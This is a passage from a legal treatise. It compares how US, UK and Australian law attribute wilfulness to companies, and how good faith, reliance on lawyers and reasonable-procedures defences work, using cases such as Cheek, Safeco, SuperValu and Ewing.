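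The bank's compliance work could count for or against a finding of wilfulness. The First Circuit relied on a memo to head tellers, an auditor's conversations with them and the branch manual as proof that the bank knew its duty. The trial judge told the jury to consider how the bank informed its staff, checked on them and carried out its policies when deciding whether it was flagrantly indifferent. Good controls could have answered the charge of indifference, but they would not have helped if the jury found that a single teller had wilfully failed to file, since the judge treated that teller's wilfulness as the bank's.

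Organisational indifference may no longer be enough under the same law. The First Circuit took the idea partly from *Thurston*, the TWA case, in which reckless disregard sufficed. But *Ratzlaf* later required knowledge of illegality for the same currency-reporting penalties.

### Good-faith efforts and punitive damages

Carole Kolstad and Tom Spangler worked in the Washington office of the American Dental Association and applied for the same senior post, which went to Spangler. A jury found that the Association had discriminated against Kolstad because of her sex and awarded her $52,718 in back pay. She also sought punitive damages, which federal discrimination law allows only if the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to the employee's federal rights. The employer must at least have perceived a risk that its discrimination would break federal law.

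Under the ordinary rules of agency, a company can owe punitive damages for what a managerial employee does in the course of the job, even if the company specifically forbade the act. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), five of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court changed that rule for discrimination cases. They held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if it was contrary to the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with the law.

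The majority worried that the ordinary rule would discourage training. A manager who has taken a course on discrimination law can hardly deny knowing about it, so an employer that trained its managers would make malice or reckless indifference easier to prove against itself. In *Hilton Hotels*, the Ninth Circuit also reasoned from incentives but reached the opposite result. It wanted companies to fear liability so that they would enforce their policies, while the US Supreme Court wanted to reward them for adopting policies at all. Both effects are plausible, and neither court had data on which was stronger.

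*Kolstad* protects a company only from punitive damages. The Association still owed the back pay, and a prosecutor relying on vicarious liability would have no reason to see the case as an obstacle. A written policy alone may not be enough for protection, because the Court noted when it sent the case back that the lower courts might need to ask whether the Association had made good-faith efforts to enforce an antidiscrimination policy. The Court did not settle how the protection applies when the wrongdoer runs the organisation. Spangler's promotion raised that problem, because the man who made the final decision held the Association's highest position.

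### Unpreventable employee misconduct

US workplace-safety law gives employers a stronger defence, which defeats the violation altogether. To establish unpreventable employee misconduct before OSHRC, the workplace-safety tribunal, an employer must prove four things:

- it had work rules designed to prevent the violation;
- it communicated those rules adequately to its employees;
- it took steps to discover breaches;
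- it enforced the rules effectively when it discovered them.

Suppose an operator at the factory removes the guard from his press to work faster. The factory has a good defence if it taught him the rule, inspected the presses and disciplined other operators it caught doing the same. If it has the rule but has never disciplined anyone, it will have to explain why.

The defence is much harder to establish when the foreman removes the guard. OSHA, the regulator, usually proves what an employer knew by proving what its supervisors knew. A foreman's breach is also evidence that the company enforced its rules laxly, because the foreman was supposed to enforce them.

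Some appeals courts do not automatically attribute a supervisor's knowledge of his own misconduct to the employer. In *W.G. Yates & Sons Construction v. OSHRC* (2006), a foreman worked on a roof without fall protection, against company policy. The Fifth Circuit held that his knowledge counted as the company's only if the company could have foreseen his misconduct. The Eleventh Circuit took a similar approach in *ComTran Group v. Department of Labor* (2013), where a supervisor dug in an unsafe trench. The Labor Department must prove that the employer knew of the danger, and the court thought that treating the supervisor's knowledge of his own breach as the employer's would automatically satisfy this requirement.

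The exception is narrow. In *Quinlan v. Secretary of Labor* (2016), a foreman and a worker under him stood on a high wall without fall protection, and the 11th Circuit counted the foreman's knowledge as the employer's. An employer usually comes to know of a violation when a foreman sees a subordinate break a safety rule, and this holds even if the foreman breaks the rule too.

### From the directing mind to senior managers in Britain

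In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, England, advertised Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d. on a window poster. A pensioner could find only packets marked 3s. 11d., and the cashier charged him the higher price. The store had sold out of the special packs, and an assistant had refilled the shelf with ordinary ones the evening before without telling the manager. The next morning the manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf.

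Advertising a price lower than the one charged was an offence whatever the seller's state of mind. Tesco could escape conviction by proving that the offence was due to "another person" and that the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Tesco had sent the store manager on a six-day course and a half-day session on the new law, and had given him a manual. A branch inspector, who was responsible for six to eight stores, visited every week, and two more layers of management supervised the inspector.

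In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the conviction. The manager was "another person" because he did not belong to the small group whose acts counted as the company's own. His carelessness therefore did not count against Tesco, which had taken care in designing and supervising its system. English courts applied the same idea to offences that require a guilty mind. They generally held a company liable only if someone who was its "directing mind and will" had the necessary intention.

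Within six weeks of the decision, a minister told Charles Fletcher-Cooke in Parliament that it had not significantly affected the law's protection (Hansard, 1971). Fletcher-Cooke protested that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". He had identified a lasting weakness in the rule, which favours large firms. If the owner of a single shop fails to check the shelf, the failure is the business's own, but a chain with hundreds of stores can put several layers of management between its board and the shelf.

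Parliament has since widened the rule. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. A 2023 version covered only economic crimes, but the 2026 rule covers every offence in the UK, with an exception for some conduct that takes place entirely abroad. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the new rule supplements the directing-mind rule rather than replacing it.

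A sound policy is no defence to this form of attribution. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that the quality of a compliance programme matters only when prosecutors decide whether prosecution is in the public interest. It adds that a company can be guilty even if it was the victim, for example where a senior manager diverts its money into a personal account. In that respect the rule is harsher than the one in *Hilton Hotels*, which requires the employee to act on the company's behalf.

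The section covers far fewer people than US vicarious liability. The manager of one Tesco store among hundreds would probably not run a "substantial part" of the company's activities, though a regional director might. Courts have had little chance to decide who qualifies. By July 2026, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version, which took effect in December 2023.

### Corporate culture in Australia

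Australia's federal Criminal Code asks what the company as a whole encouraged or tolerated. Where an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, section 12.3 attributes that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a guide for practitioners, sets out several ways to prove this:

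- The board of directors committed, authorised or permitted the offence.
- A "high managerial agent", meaning someone senior enough to represent the company's policy, did so. The company escapes this route if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct.
- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the violation.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

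"Corporate culture" includes attitudes, practices and written rules. It can exist in the company generally or only in the part where the offence took place. A court may consider whether the employee reasonably expected a high managerial agent to permit the offence. A prosecutor can therefore use the unwritten rules of one office to show that the official policy was not the real one. If the culture was bad enough, even a junior employee's intention can count as the company's.

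Lawyers disagree about whether any individual has to be at fault. The criminal-law scholar Eric Colvin argues that intention or knowledge can lie in a company's culture, even if no employee had it. The Attorney-General's Department rejects this view. In its example, a crane driver at a construction company that neglects safety breaks the rules and kills a rigger. The company might be guilty of manslaughter by negligence. But if its bad culture could also count as an intention to kill, there would be no difference between manslaughter and murder. The department therefore says that convicting the company of murder would require proof that the driver had the necessary state of mind.

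On the official reading, Australian law combines the conduct of different employees only to establish negligence. Under the rule in the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, a company can be negligent when a court views its employees' conduct as a whole, even if no employee was individually negligent. This rule answers the main objection to collective knowledge because it treats a company's failure to put together what its employees knew as carelessness rather than knowledge.

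The culture test is attractive for judging compliance policies because it depends directly on whether a policy governed what people did, but it is complicated to apply. The Attorney-General ordered a review of the whole corporate-fault regime partly because of its complexity, according to the terms of reference printed by the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020).

### Three violations at the tax firm

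Suppose the tax firm has four offices, trains its preparers and reviews their files. Suppose also that the US, Britain and Australia all make it an offence to wilfully omit the eligibility check. The omission could happen in three ways:

- **Rogue junior:** a preparer who knows the law skips the check on three files to get through her work faster, and marks them as complete.
- **Rogue manager:** the head of one office orders preparers to skip the checks during the last week of the filing season, against the firm's policy.
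- **Nobody knew:** a software update removes the reminder to do the check. A technician knows that the reminder has gone, a trainer knows that preparers depend on it, and a partner knows that the law requires the check. None of them knows what the other two know.

| Rule | Rogue junior | Rogue manager | Nobody knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vicarious liability | Wilful | Wilful | Wilful only if the firm was flagrantly indifferent, where the law accepts that |
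| English directing-mind rule | Not wilful | Probably not wilful | Not wilful |
| UK senior-manager rule | Not wilful | Wilful if the office head is a senior manager | Not wilful |
| Australian corporate-culture test | Wilful only if the firm's culture was at fault | Probably wilful | Not wilful on the official reading |

The hardest case for a firm that has done everything right is a junior employee who wilfully breaks the law despite the firm's policy. Under US vicarious liability, her wilfulness is attributed to the firm because she was doing her ordinary work and saving the firm time. The policy may still persuade a prosecutor not to charge the firm, or a judge to reduce the fine. The firm would be much safer in a discrimination claim for punitive damages, because ordinary agency rules already protect most employers from them when the acts are those of non-managerial staff.

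The office head's order is more dangerous for the firm. He runs a quarter of its business, which could well be a "substantial part" under the UK rule. In Australia, the firm might lose even if it showed that it exercised due diligence to stop him, because a week of checks skipped on his orders could itself amount to a culture of non-compliance in that office. In a US claim for punitive damages, *Kolstad* would help the firm if it could show that it seriously tried to enforce its policy.

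If nobody knew that preparers were filing unchecked returns, the collective-knowledge doctrine would still let a US court treat the firm as knowing it. That knowledge is not enough for a wilful violation under the instructions in *Bank of New England*, because no employee wilfully omitted the check and a firm that trains staff and reviews files is not flagrantly indifferent. Wilfulness would be similarly difficult to establish if an autonomous AI agent had skipped the checks without any employee knowing. The firm's position would change if its reviewers had reported the missing checks to a partner who did nothing, because the partner would then have known enough, and a partner's knowledge is likely to count under every rule in the table.

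## Good faith: honest belief and reasonable belief

A partner whose knowledge counts as the tax firm's may argue that he honestly believed the files complied. Whether this helps depends on how the law defines good faith. Some laws accept any belief the person really held, however foolish. Others require a belief that a sensible person could have held. A third group requires the belief to be both honest and reasonable, and often makes the firm prove both.

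The choice between testing for honest belief and testing for reasonable belief matters most for two kinds of firm. One sincerely holds a view of the law that no competent adviser would share. The other can point to a view that a judge might well accept, but that nobody at the firm believed when they acted. A test of honesty alone excuses the first firm and punishes the second, while a test of reasonableness alone does the reverse.

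### An honest belief, however unreasonable

John Cheek, an American Airlines pilot, stopped filing proper income tax returns after 1979. By mid-1980 he was claiming 60 withholding allowances, which reduced the tax his employer deducted from his pay. He had attended seminars run by a group that considered the tax system unconstitutional, and he said he sincerely believed that wages were not income. Prosecutors charged him with wilfully failing to file and wilfully trying to evade tax.

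A lawyer had warned Cheek in 1980 or 1981 that courts rejected his argument about wages as frivolous, and he had joined at least four civil cases in which judges dismissed similar arguments. Even so, the jurors twice told the judge that they were divided over whether he had "honestly & reasonably" believed he owed nothing. The judge then instructed them that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defence, and they convicted him about two hours later. At least two jurors left notes saying he had been sincere.

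In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside Cheek's tax conviction. A tax crime is wilful only if the defendant voluntarily and intentionally violates a legal duty he knows about, and a defendant who honestly believes he has no such duty does not know about it. Ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, but the Court read "willfully" in the criminal tax statutes as creating an exception, because the tax code is so complex that people trying to obey it can break it by mistake.

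The exception covers misunderstanding the law but not disagreeing with it. Cheek also argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional, and the Court held that this belief was irrelevant even if sincere, because it showed that he knew what the code required and had decided the requirement was invalid. He could have paid the tax, claimed a refund and challenged the law in court.

Justice Scalia thought this distinction impossible to defend, since someone who believes a law is void does not believe that it imposes a duty. He warned that, by the same reasoning, taxpayers who ignore a regulation because they think it contradicts the statute would be acting wilfully. Regulated firms face the same danger, because they often understand an agency's rule but think the agency had no power to make it.

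Justice Blackmun, dissenting, feared that the ruling would encourage people to cling to frivolous views, hoping to persuade a jury of their sincerity. The majority answered that jurors may treat the unreasonableness of a belief as evidence that the defendant never held it. A second jury convicted Cheek at his retrial. An honest-belief rule does not require a firm to do research or take legal advice, but both still help it show that its belief was sincere. A dated memo explaining the firm's reading of the law is much better evidence of sincerity than a partner's later testimony.

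### Honest and reasonable: the wage laws

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the US law on minimum wages and overtime, requires both honest belief and reasonable belief for a good-faith defence. An employer that underpays its workers normally owes them the missing wages plus an equal amount, known as liquidated damages. Under section 260 of title 29 of the US Code, a court may reduce or cancel the liquidated damages if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for believing that it was complying. Even if the employer proves both, the judge can refuse. The good-faith rule in workplace-safety law also requires a reasonable belief, but there it bears on whether the violation was wilful.

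Section 259 offers much stronger protection, removing liability if the employer proves that it acted in good faith, in conformity with and in reliance on a written ruling or interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. The employer can also rely on the Division's established enforcement policy towards its class of employers. The protection survives even if the agency later withdraws the guidance or a court finds it invalid. A local inspector's spoken assurance does not qualify, and an employer that followed only part of a ruling has not acted in conformity with it.

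Suppose an employer has underpaid overtime by $100,000 a year for several years because it wrongly classed its shift leaders as exempt managers. Its bill depends on what each side can prove:

| Employer's state of mind | Back pay | Liquidated damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the classification was illegal, or was reckless | $300,000 (three years) | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Believed it was legal, without reasonable grounds | $200,000 (two years) | $200,000 | $400,000 |
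| Believed it was legal, with reasonable grounds | $200,000 (two years) | None, if the judge agrees | $200,000 |
| Relied in good faith on a written ruling that it followed | None | None | None |

A merely careless employer therefore avoids the third year of back pay, as under *Richland Shoe*, but still pays double. Section 260 puts the burden of proof on the employer, so an employer with no record of how it chose the classification could defeat the charge of wilfulness and still fail to prove good faith.

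### A reasonable reading of the law

Safeco, an insurer, used credit reports to set prices for new customers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to notify consumers when it takes an "adverse action" against them because of a credit report. For insurance, the Act's definition includes "an increase in any charge" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2007). Many insurers assumed that this did not cover new customers, reasoning that a price cannot increase for someone who has not yet paid one. Safeco therefore sent new customers no notices.

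A company that "willfully fails to comply" can owe each consumer between $100 and $1,000 in statutory damages, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). An insurer that wilfully failed to notify a million people would owe at least $100 million.

The Supreme Court decided the case in 2007, in four steps:

1. **Safeco misread the Act.** A first premium can be an "increase", a point on which the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit, as that court recorded when the case came back to it in *Spano v. Safeco Insurance* (2008).
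2. **"Willfully" includes reckless disregard.** The Court carried over the test from *Thurston* and *Richland Shoe*.
3. **A wrong reading is not necessarily a reckless one.** The Federal Bar Association (2007) quotes the test: the company must have run a risk of violating the law "substantially greater" than the risk that comes with a merely careless reading.
4. **Safeco did not run that risk.** Its reading had some basis in the words of the Act, and the trial court had agreed with it. No federal appeals court or Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance had warned Safeco against it.

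*Supreme Court Decision Regarding Standard for "Willful" Violations of the FCRA*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes Safeco's interpretation as incorrect but not "objectively unreasonable". The ruling makes sense where a law is unclear and no authority has explained it. The risk of breaking such a law is not obvious, and a firm that picks a plausible reading has done little that deserves punishment.

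Judges can apply this test without deciding what the law means. In *Marie Ann Fuges v. Southwest Financial Services* (2012), a company that supplied property reports to lenders argued that the Act did not apply to its business. The trial court ruled that this view was not unreasonable, so no jury could find a wilful violation. It did not decide whether the Act covered the company. Such a ruling leaves the law as unclear as before, and the next firm can make the same argument.

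### Justifications invented after the event

A footnote in *Safeco* also stated that evidence of bad faith was irrelevant unless the company's conduct was objectively reckless. Taken literally, this protects a firm that was sure it was breaking the law, as long as its lawyers can later find a respectable argument that it was not. Defendants accused of defrauding the government relied on this idea for years, commonly even where there was evidence that they knew they were doing wrong, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Post Hoc "Objective Reasonableness" Standard* by The Anti-Fraud Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers.

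The Supreme Court first faced the problem in patent law, where a judge can triple the damages for egregious infringement. Stryker and Zimmer both sold devices that surgeons use to clean tissue. The jury heard that Zimmer had all but told its designers to copy Stryker's products and had put off worrying about the legal consequences. The trial judge tripled the damages to more than $228 million. An appeals court cancelled the increase because Zimmer had presented "reasonable defenses" at trial. Under that court's rule, such a defence protected an infringer even if no one at the company had thought of it before the lawsuit.

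In *Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc.* (2016), which also decided Zimmer's case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule because it let an infringer escape higher damages "solely on the strength of his attorney's ingenuity". The Court held that courts should generally judge culpability by what a person knew when they acted. It left open whether Zimmer owed triple damages, but said that its trial defence could not settle the question. It set aside the *Safeco* footnote, reasoning that patent law had long treated bad faith as an independent reason for higher damages.

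The False Claims Act case concerned two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway. The government's health programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, often capped what they paid for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. After Walmart began selling many drugs for $4 a month in 2006, both companies matched competitors' prices on request, and Safeway also ran a discount club. Whistleblowers sued, alleging that the companies kept reporting their higher list prices to the government. They had evidence that from 2008 to 2012, when Safeway sold a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug for cash, it charged $10 in 94 percent of sales, while reporting prices as high as $108.

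The phrase "usual and customary" is ambiguous, but the companies' files suggested that they understood it. A firm that managed drug benefits told both companies in 2006 that the phrase meant discounted prices. SuperValu executives described their discount programme as a "stealthy approach". In one document, Safeway told staff to match Walmart's prices but not to put this in writing, because its official policy was not to match them.

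The lower courts had ruled for the companies anyway. They reasoned from *Safeco* that a company could not "knowingly" make a false claim if some reasonable person might have thought the claim was true. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said that an honest misreading might have been forgivable, but the possibility that other people might honestly misread the phrase did not excuse companies that had read it correctly. Whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim.

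The Court compared the companies to a driver who passes a sign saying "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but if a police officer has just told the driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, the driver cannot defend going 80 by saying that someone else might have read the sign differently. The Court left the lower courts to decide what the companies had believed.

The companies' case for an objective test has some merit. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that filed a brief supporting them, argued that such a test gives defendants the due-process protection that punitive penalties call for. A test of belief also exposes firms to expensive searches through internal emails, where an employee's passing doubt may look like knowledge. But the due-process concern about fair warning is weak when a firm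 had actually been warned. The Court's three routes to liability all require at least awareness of a substantial risk that the claim was false, so a firm that honestly chose a plausible reading keeps most of its protection.

*SuperValu* did not overrule *Safeco*, so lower courts have still had to apply *Safeco* to credit reporting since 2023. The Court explained that *Safeco* interpreted a different word, "willfully", in a different statute, and left open whether the footnote makes a company's private beliefs irrelevant in credit reporting cases. An insurer whose emails show that it thought its own reading was wrong could still cite the footnote. The consumers would reply that, according to *SuperValu*, *Safeco* never created a purely objective safe harbour. They would have a strong case, because the insurer in *Safeco* had acted on its mistaken reading, whereas the footnote would protect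 a company that never believed its reading.

Outside credit reporting, *Safeco* is weaker support for a firm that knew it was breaking the law, because the test that *Thurston* and *Richland Shoe* apply to employers treats actual knowledge as wilful, separately from recklessness. An employer that knew it was underpaying its staff would gain little by showing that another employer could have made the same mistake innocently.

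### Mistakes about the law and slips in execution

A firm may understand a rule but fail to carry it out, or it may misunderstand the rule and carry out its own instructions perfectly. Some defences cover only the first kind of error.

In 2006 an Ohio law firm, Carlisle, sued to foreclose on Karen Jerman's home on behalf of a mortgage company. Its notice told her that it would assume the debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. She had already paid the debt in full, and the firm withdrew the case. Jerman then sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, arguing that the Act did not let it require a written dispute. Courts were divided on this question, and the trial judge agreed with her. The firm still won in the lower courts because the Act excuses an unintentional violation that results from a genuine error despite procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid any such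 error".

In *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer & Ulrich, L. P. A* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this defence does not cover a debt collector's misreading of the Act. The majority started from the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. It thought that "procedures" more naturally meant routines for catching clerical or factual errors, such as a wrong address or a payment credited to the wrong account. It also noted that Congress had dealt with legal uncertainty elsewhere in the Act by protecting collectors who follow an FTC advisory opinion in good faith. That protection had limited practical use because the FTC had issued only four such opinions in the previous decade.

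*Jerman* is consistent with *Safeco* because the Court was interpreting a defence to ordinary liability. It noted that Congress had not limited the Act to "willful" violations, a word that in civil law more often excludes mistakes about the law. The same misreading can therefore defeat an accusation of wilfulness under one statute but provide no defence to ordinary liability under another.

Congress can excuse legal mistakes, as it does in copyright law. The law firm Fross Zelnick explains in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P* that not knowing the law can excuse an inaccurate copyright registration just as not knowing the facts can. One reason is that novelists and painters fill in these forms without legal training. Debt collectors, whose business is to enforce legal obligations, have a weaker claim to such leniency.

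### Relying on a lawyer

The usual way to show that a legal mistake was honest and reasonable is to show that a lawyer made it too. US courts generally expect a defendant who relies on legal advice to have:

- sought the advice before acting, in order to find out whether the plan was lawful;
- chosen a lawyer it believed to be competent;
- told the lawyer every important fact it knew;
- followed the advice it received.

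In most criminal cases, such advice is evidence of the defendant's state of mind rather than a separate defence. It helps the defendant little where "wilful" means only that they intended the act.

Of the conditions, full disclosure tests the firm's honesty most directly. Pentalpha failed to meet it in *Global-Tech* because it did not tell its lawyer that its fryer was a copy. Shopping for a convenient opinion also casts doubt on good faith. Cheek produced a lawyer's letter supporting his view of the tax on wages, but another lawyer had already told him that the courts rejected that view.

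Conversations between lawyers and clients are normally privileged, so opponents cannot see them. A firm that tells a court that its lawyers approved a plan gives up that privilege, usually for its other communications on the same subject as well. It cannot produce a memo approving the plan and withhold an earlier one describing it as risky. The Second Circuit went further in *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a securities-fraud case, holding that a defendant who testified that he had thought his conduct was lawful would open his lawyers' advice to questioning, even if he never mentioned the advice. A firm may therefore have to choose between arguing good faith and keeping its legal advice confidential.

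A firm that never consulted a lawyer is not necessarily reckless. In patent law, Congress has barred courts from using the lack of a legal opinion as proof of wilful infringement. Justice Breyer gave a practical reason for this in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Halo* decision, writing that such opinions could cost up to $100,000 per patent, which might stop a small business from getting started. He also thought an engineer could sometimes reasonably conclude that a patent was invalid. Pulse, the defendant in *Halo*, had kept selling its products after one of its engineers reached that conclusion.

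### A policy that faithfully applies the wrong rule

Suppose the tax firm's partners decide that the law lets them rely on last year's eligibility check for returning clients. They write this into the policy, train everyone and review the files. The law in fact requires a new check every year. Of the firm's 1,000 files, 400 belong to returning clients, and preparers follow the policy in all of them. The result is 400 violations, compared with three at the firm that merely forgot some checks. The reviewers cannot find these violations because they compare the files with the policy rather than the law.

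If "wilful" means intentionally omitting the check, the policy weakens the defence, because these preparers left the check out on instructions rather than by forgetting it. A procedures defence like the one in *Jerman* would fail too, however carefully the firm ran its system.

The firm has a much stronger defence where wilfulness requires knowledge or recklessness. Under the rule in *Cheek*, the violations are not wilful if the partners sincerely believed their reading, even if no one else would have. Under *Safeco*, much depends on the text. If the law requires only that a preparer document eligibility, relying on last year's documents is at least arguable. If the text specifies "for each return", the firm's reading has almost no basis. A law modelled on section 260 would also require the firm to prove it had reasonable grounds, so the partners would need some record of the research or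 advice behind the policy.

If a partner wrote in an email when the firm adopted the policy that its interpretation was probably wrong but would save hundreds of hours, the firm could no longer claim an honest belief. The reasoning in *SuperValu* would allow a court to find that the firm acted knowingly. Only a purely objective reading of *Safeco* might still protect it.

A firm that started out honest can end up in the same position over time. If the tax authority publishes guidance two years later stating that preparers must repeat the check every year, the firm's old reading is no longer reasonable from then on. If a partner reads the guidance and leaves the policy unchanged, the firm's 400 honest mistakes a year become knowing violations, even though the preparers are doing nothing differently.

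## Reasonable procedures as a defence, and how they are judged

The tax firm that applied the wrong rule in good faith could argue that point only where liability depended on what it believed. Strict liability excludes that argument, but legislatures sometimes add a procedures defence, which requires a firm to prove that it maintained reasonable procedures to prevent the violation. Tribunals then have to judge procedures that have already failed at least once.

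### Debt collectors

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act generally makes US debt collectors liable even for violations they did not intend. Under section 1692k(c) of title 15 of the US Code, a collector escapes if it proves three things by a preponderance of the evidence:

- the violation was not intentional;
- it resulted from a genuine error (the statute's term is "bona fide");
- the collector maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error.

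Misreading the Act does not count as such an error, as the Supreme Court held in *Jerman*.

In *Ewing v. MED-1 Solutions, LLC* (February 2022, reproduced on FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit applied the third element to two collectors. Each had reported a debt to a credit agency without mentioning that the consumer disputed it, because a faxed letter never reached the right people.

A receptionist at MED-1 Solutions sent Laura Ewing's dispute letter to the client-care department instead of the legal department, but routed five others correctly that day. MED-1 had two written policies that explained, step by step, where legal faxes should go. Ewing argued that it also needed a rule telling other departments to pass on faxes that reached them by mistake. The court disagreed and ruled for MED-1, because the existing steps would have prevented the error if the receptionist had followed them.

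The other collector, Receivables Performance Management, had stopped checking its fax inbox months before September Webster's lawyer faxed it a letter, and had told nobody. Its fax number was still on a national register of licensed collectors, and the line still confirmed that faxes had arrived. The company had general policies on disputed debts and updated its staff on procedure every year, and the trial judge found this sufficient. The Seventh Circuit reversed. It said the company needed procedures to address "the actual error that occurred", and it had none to ensure that someone read the faxes or that people stopped sending them.

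Webster also argued that the violation was intentional because Receivables had abandoned the inbox on purpose. The court replied that only the violation has to be unintentional, not the decision that led to it. Receivables passed the first element but failed the third, which shows that a firm can lose a procedures defence even if no one has shown that it broke the law wilfully.

In *Owen v. I.C. System, Inc* (2011), the Eleventh Circuit split the third element into two questions: whether the collector actually used its procedures, and whether they were suited to preventing the specific error. Kendra Owen owed a vet for treating her cat. Her agreement allowed simple interest of 1.5 percent a month, but the vet charged interest on interest and added a "7% Interest" fee of $28.61 that the agreement did not mention. The compounding cost her less than a dollar. I.C. System demanded the full amount.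 When she disputed it, the company obtained the vet's paperwork, forwarded it to her and kept demanding payment. Comparing her agreement with the account statement would have revealed both errors.

I.C. System relied on three procedures. Its contract told the vet to submit only valid debts, it paused collection and obtained the paperwork once Owen objected, and it invited her to get in touch if she still disagreed. The court accepted that the company really did these things but found that they were not designed to prevent this kind of error:

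- The pause and the paperwork were already legal duties, and a collector cannot earn a defence to one violation by obeying the rest of the Act.
- The invitation came after the first unlawful demand.
- The contract was a four-year-old form that left all the checking to the vet, whom the Act does not regulate.

The court's main complaint was that I.C. System offered no evidence of internal checks or staff training. The company had earlier withheld its manuals and training materials from Owen by arguing that they were trade secrets, but a firm that relies on its controls as a defence has to be willing to disclose them.

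Training might well have changed the result. The Eleventh Circuit contrasted the case with *Wilhelm v. Credico* (2008), in which another collector also charged interest on interest. That collector kept the defence because it had trained its employees to separate unpaid principal from past-due interest.

Simple procedures can be enough. In *Abdollahzadeh v. Mandarich Law Group* (2019), published by the Caselaw Access Project, a law firm tried to collect a credit-card debt after Illinois's five-year time limit had passed. Its client's records listed a June 2011 payment as the last one, but that payment had bounced, and the last one to clear was in August 2010. The client's parent company ran a nightly computer check for expired debts, the client swore that its figures were correct, and a lawyer at the firm compared the payment date with the time limit. A closer look would have shown that the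 balance was the same before and after the supposed payment. The Seventh Circuit still ruled for the firm, saying that the Act requires reasonable precautions, which need not be state of the art.

The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits both accept that collectors need not independently verify every debt. But the Seventh excused a discrepancy that a careful reader could have spotted, and the Eleventh did not. The most likely reason is that Mandarich had someone check each account for the kind of error that occurred, whereas I.C. System could not show that it checked anything.

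### Rules that list the procedures

Even after reading these cases, a firm will find it hard to know in advance how extensive its procedures must be. Regulators can help by describing the procedures that qualify for the defence. CUInsight's *Texts and bona fide errors under Regulation F* explains that Regulation F, which implements the debt-collection law, does this for text messages that reach someone other than the debtor.

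The US do-not-call rules give a longer list. A business may not make sales calls to a home number on the national do-not-call registry without permission. Under the regulation, which appears in the eCFR as *Delivery restrictions*, the business is not liable if it can demonstrate that the violation resulted from error and that its routine practice meets five standards:

- It has established and implemented written procedures.
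- It has trained its staff, and anyone who helps it comply, in those procedures.
- It keeps a list of numbers that it may not contact.
- It screens out registered numbers with a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old, and keeps records of how it does this.
- It has a process to ensure that it uses the registry only for compliance, and it pays for its own access instead of sharing the cost.

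This safe harbour is more predictable than the debt-collection defence, but a firm can meet many of its requirements on paper, so the outcome may depend on how closely a court examines the firm's procedures. The Eastern District of Wisconsin did not examine them very closely in *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026). David Van Elzen had registered his number in 2011 and received four texts about home warranties in 2024. The company said he had requested information through its website. He denied this, and the judge held that only a jury could decide who was right. The company still won because it qualified for the safe harbour even if he had never consented. It had a written policy, a training manual, software that blocked numbers on its own list, and a subscription to the national registry.

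Van Elzen objected that the company had not shown that it used the registry to prevent illegal calls. The judge answered that the company contacted only people it reasonably believed had consented, and that buying access to the registry was enough. That is generous, since a firm can buy access and never check a number against the registry. On Van Elzen's account, the real danger was that somebody else had typed his number into a web form, but the judge did not ask whether the company had a procedure for verifying such requests. In Webster's case, the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind the Wisconsin court, had required procedures to be more closely matched to the error, although under a different statute.

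The SEC's insider-trading rule sets a general standard for procedures and gives examples. Suppose a bank's advisers know that a client is about to bid for a company, and a fund manager in another part of the bank buys that company's shares. The bank as a whole had inside information when it traded. Rule 10b5-1(c)(2) (eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*) gives the bank a defence if it demonstrates that the fund manager was unaware of the information and that the bank had implemented reasonable policies and procedures, given the nature of its business, to ensure that its decision-makers would not trade illegally. These may include bans on trading shares about which the bank holds inside information, or barriers that keep such information from its traders.

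This defence requires both that the fund manager did not know about the bid and that the bank had a barrier in place. The rule is therefore a compromise on collective knowledge, the doctrine that the First Circuit endorsed in *Bank of New England*. A firm can avoid having its departments' knowledge combined, but only if it took reasonable steps to keep that knowledge separate.

### Due diligence in Canada

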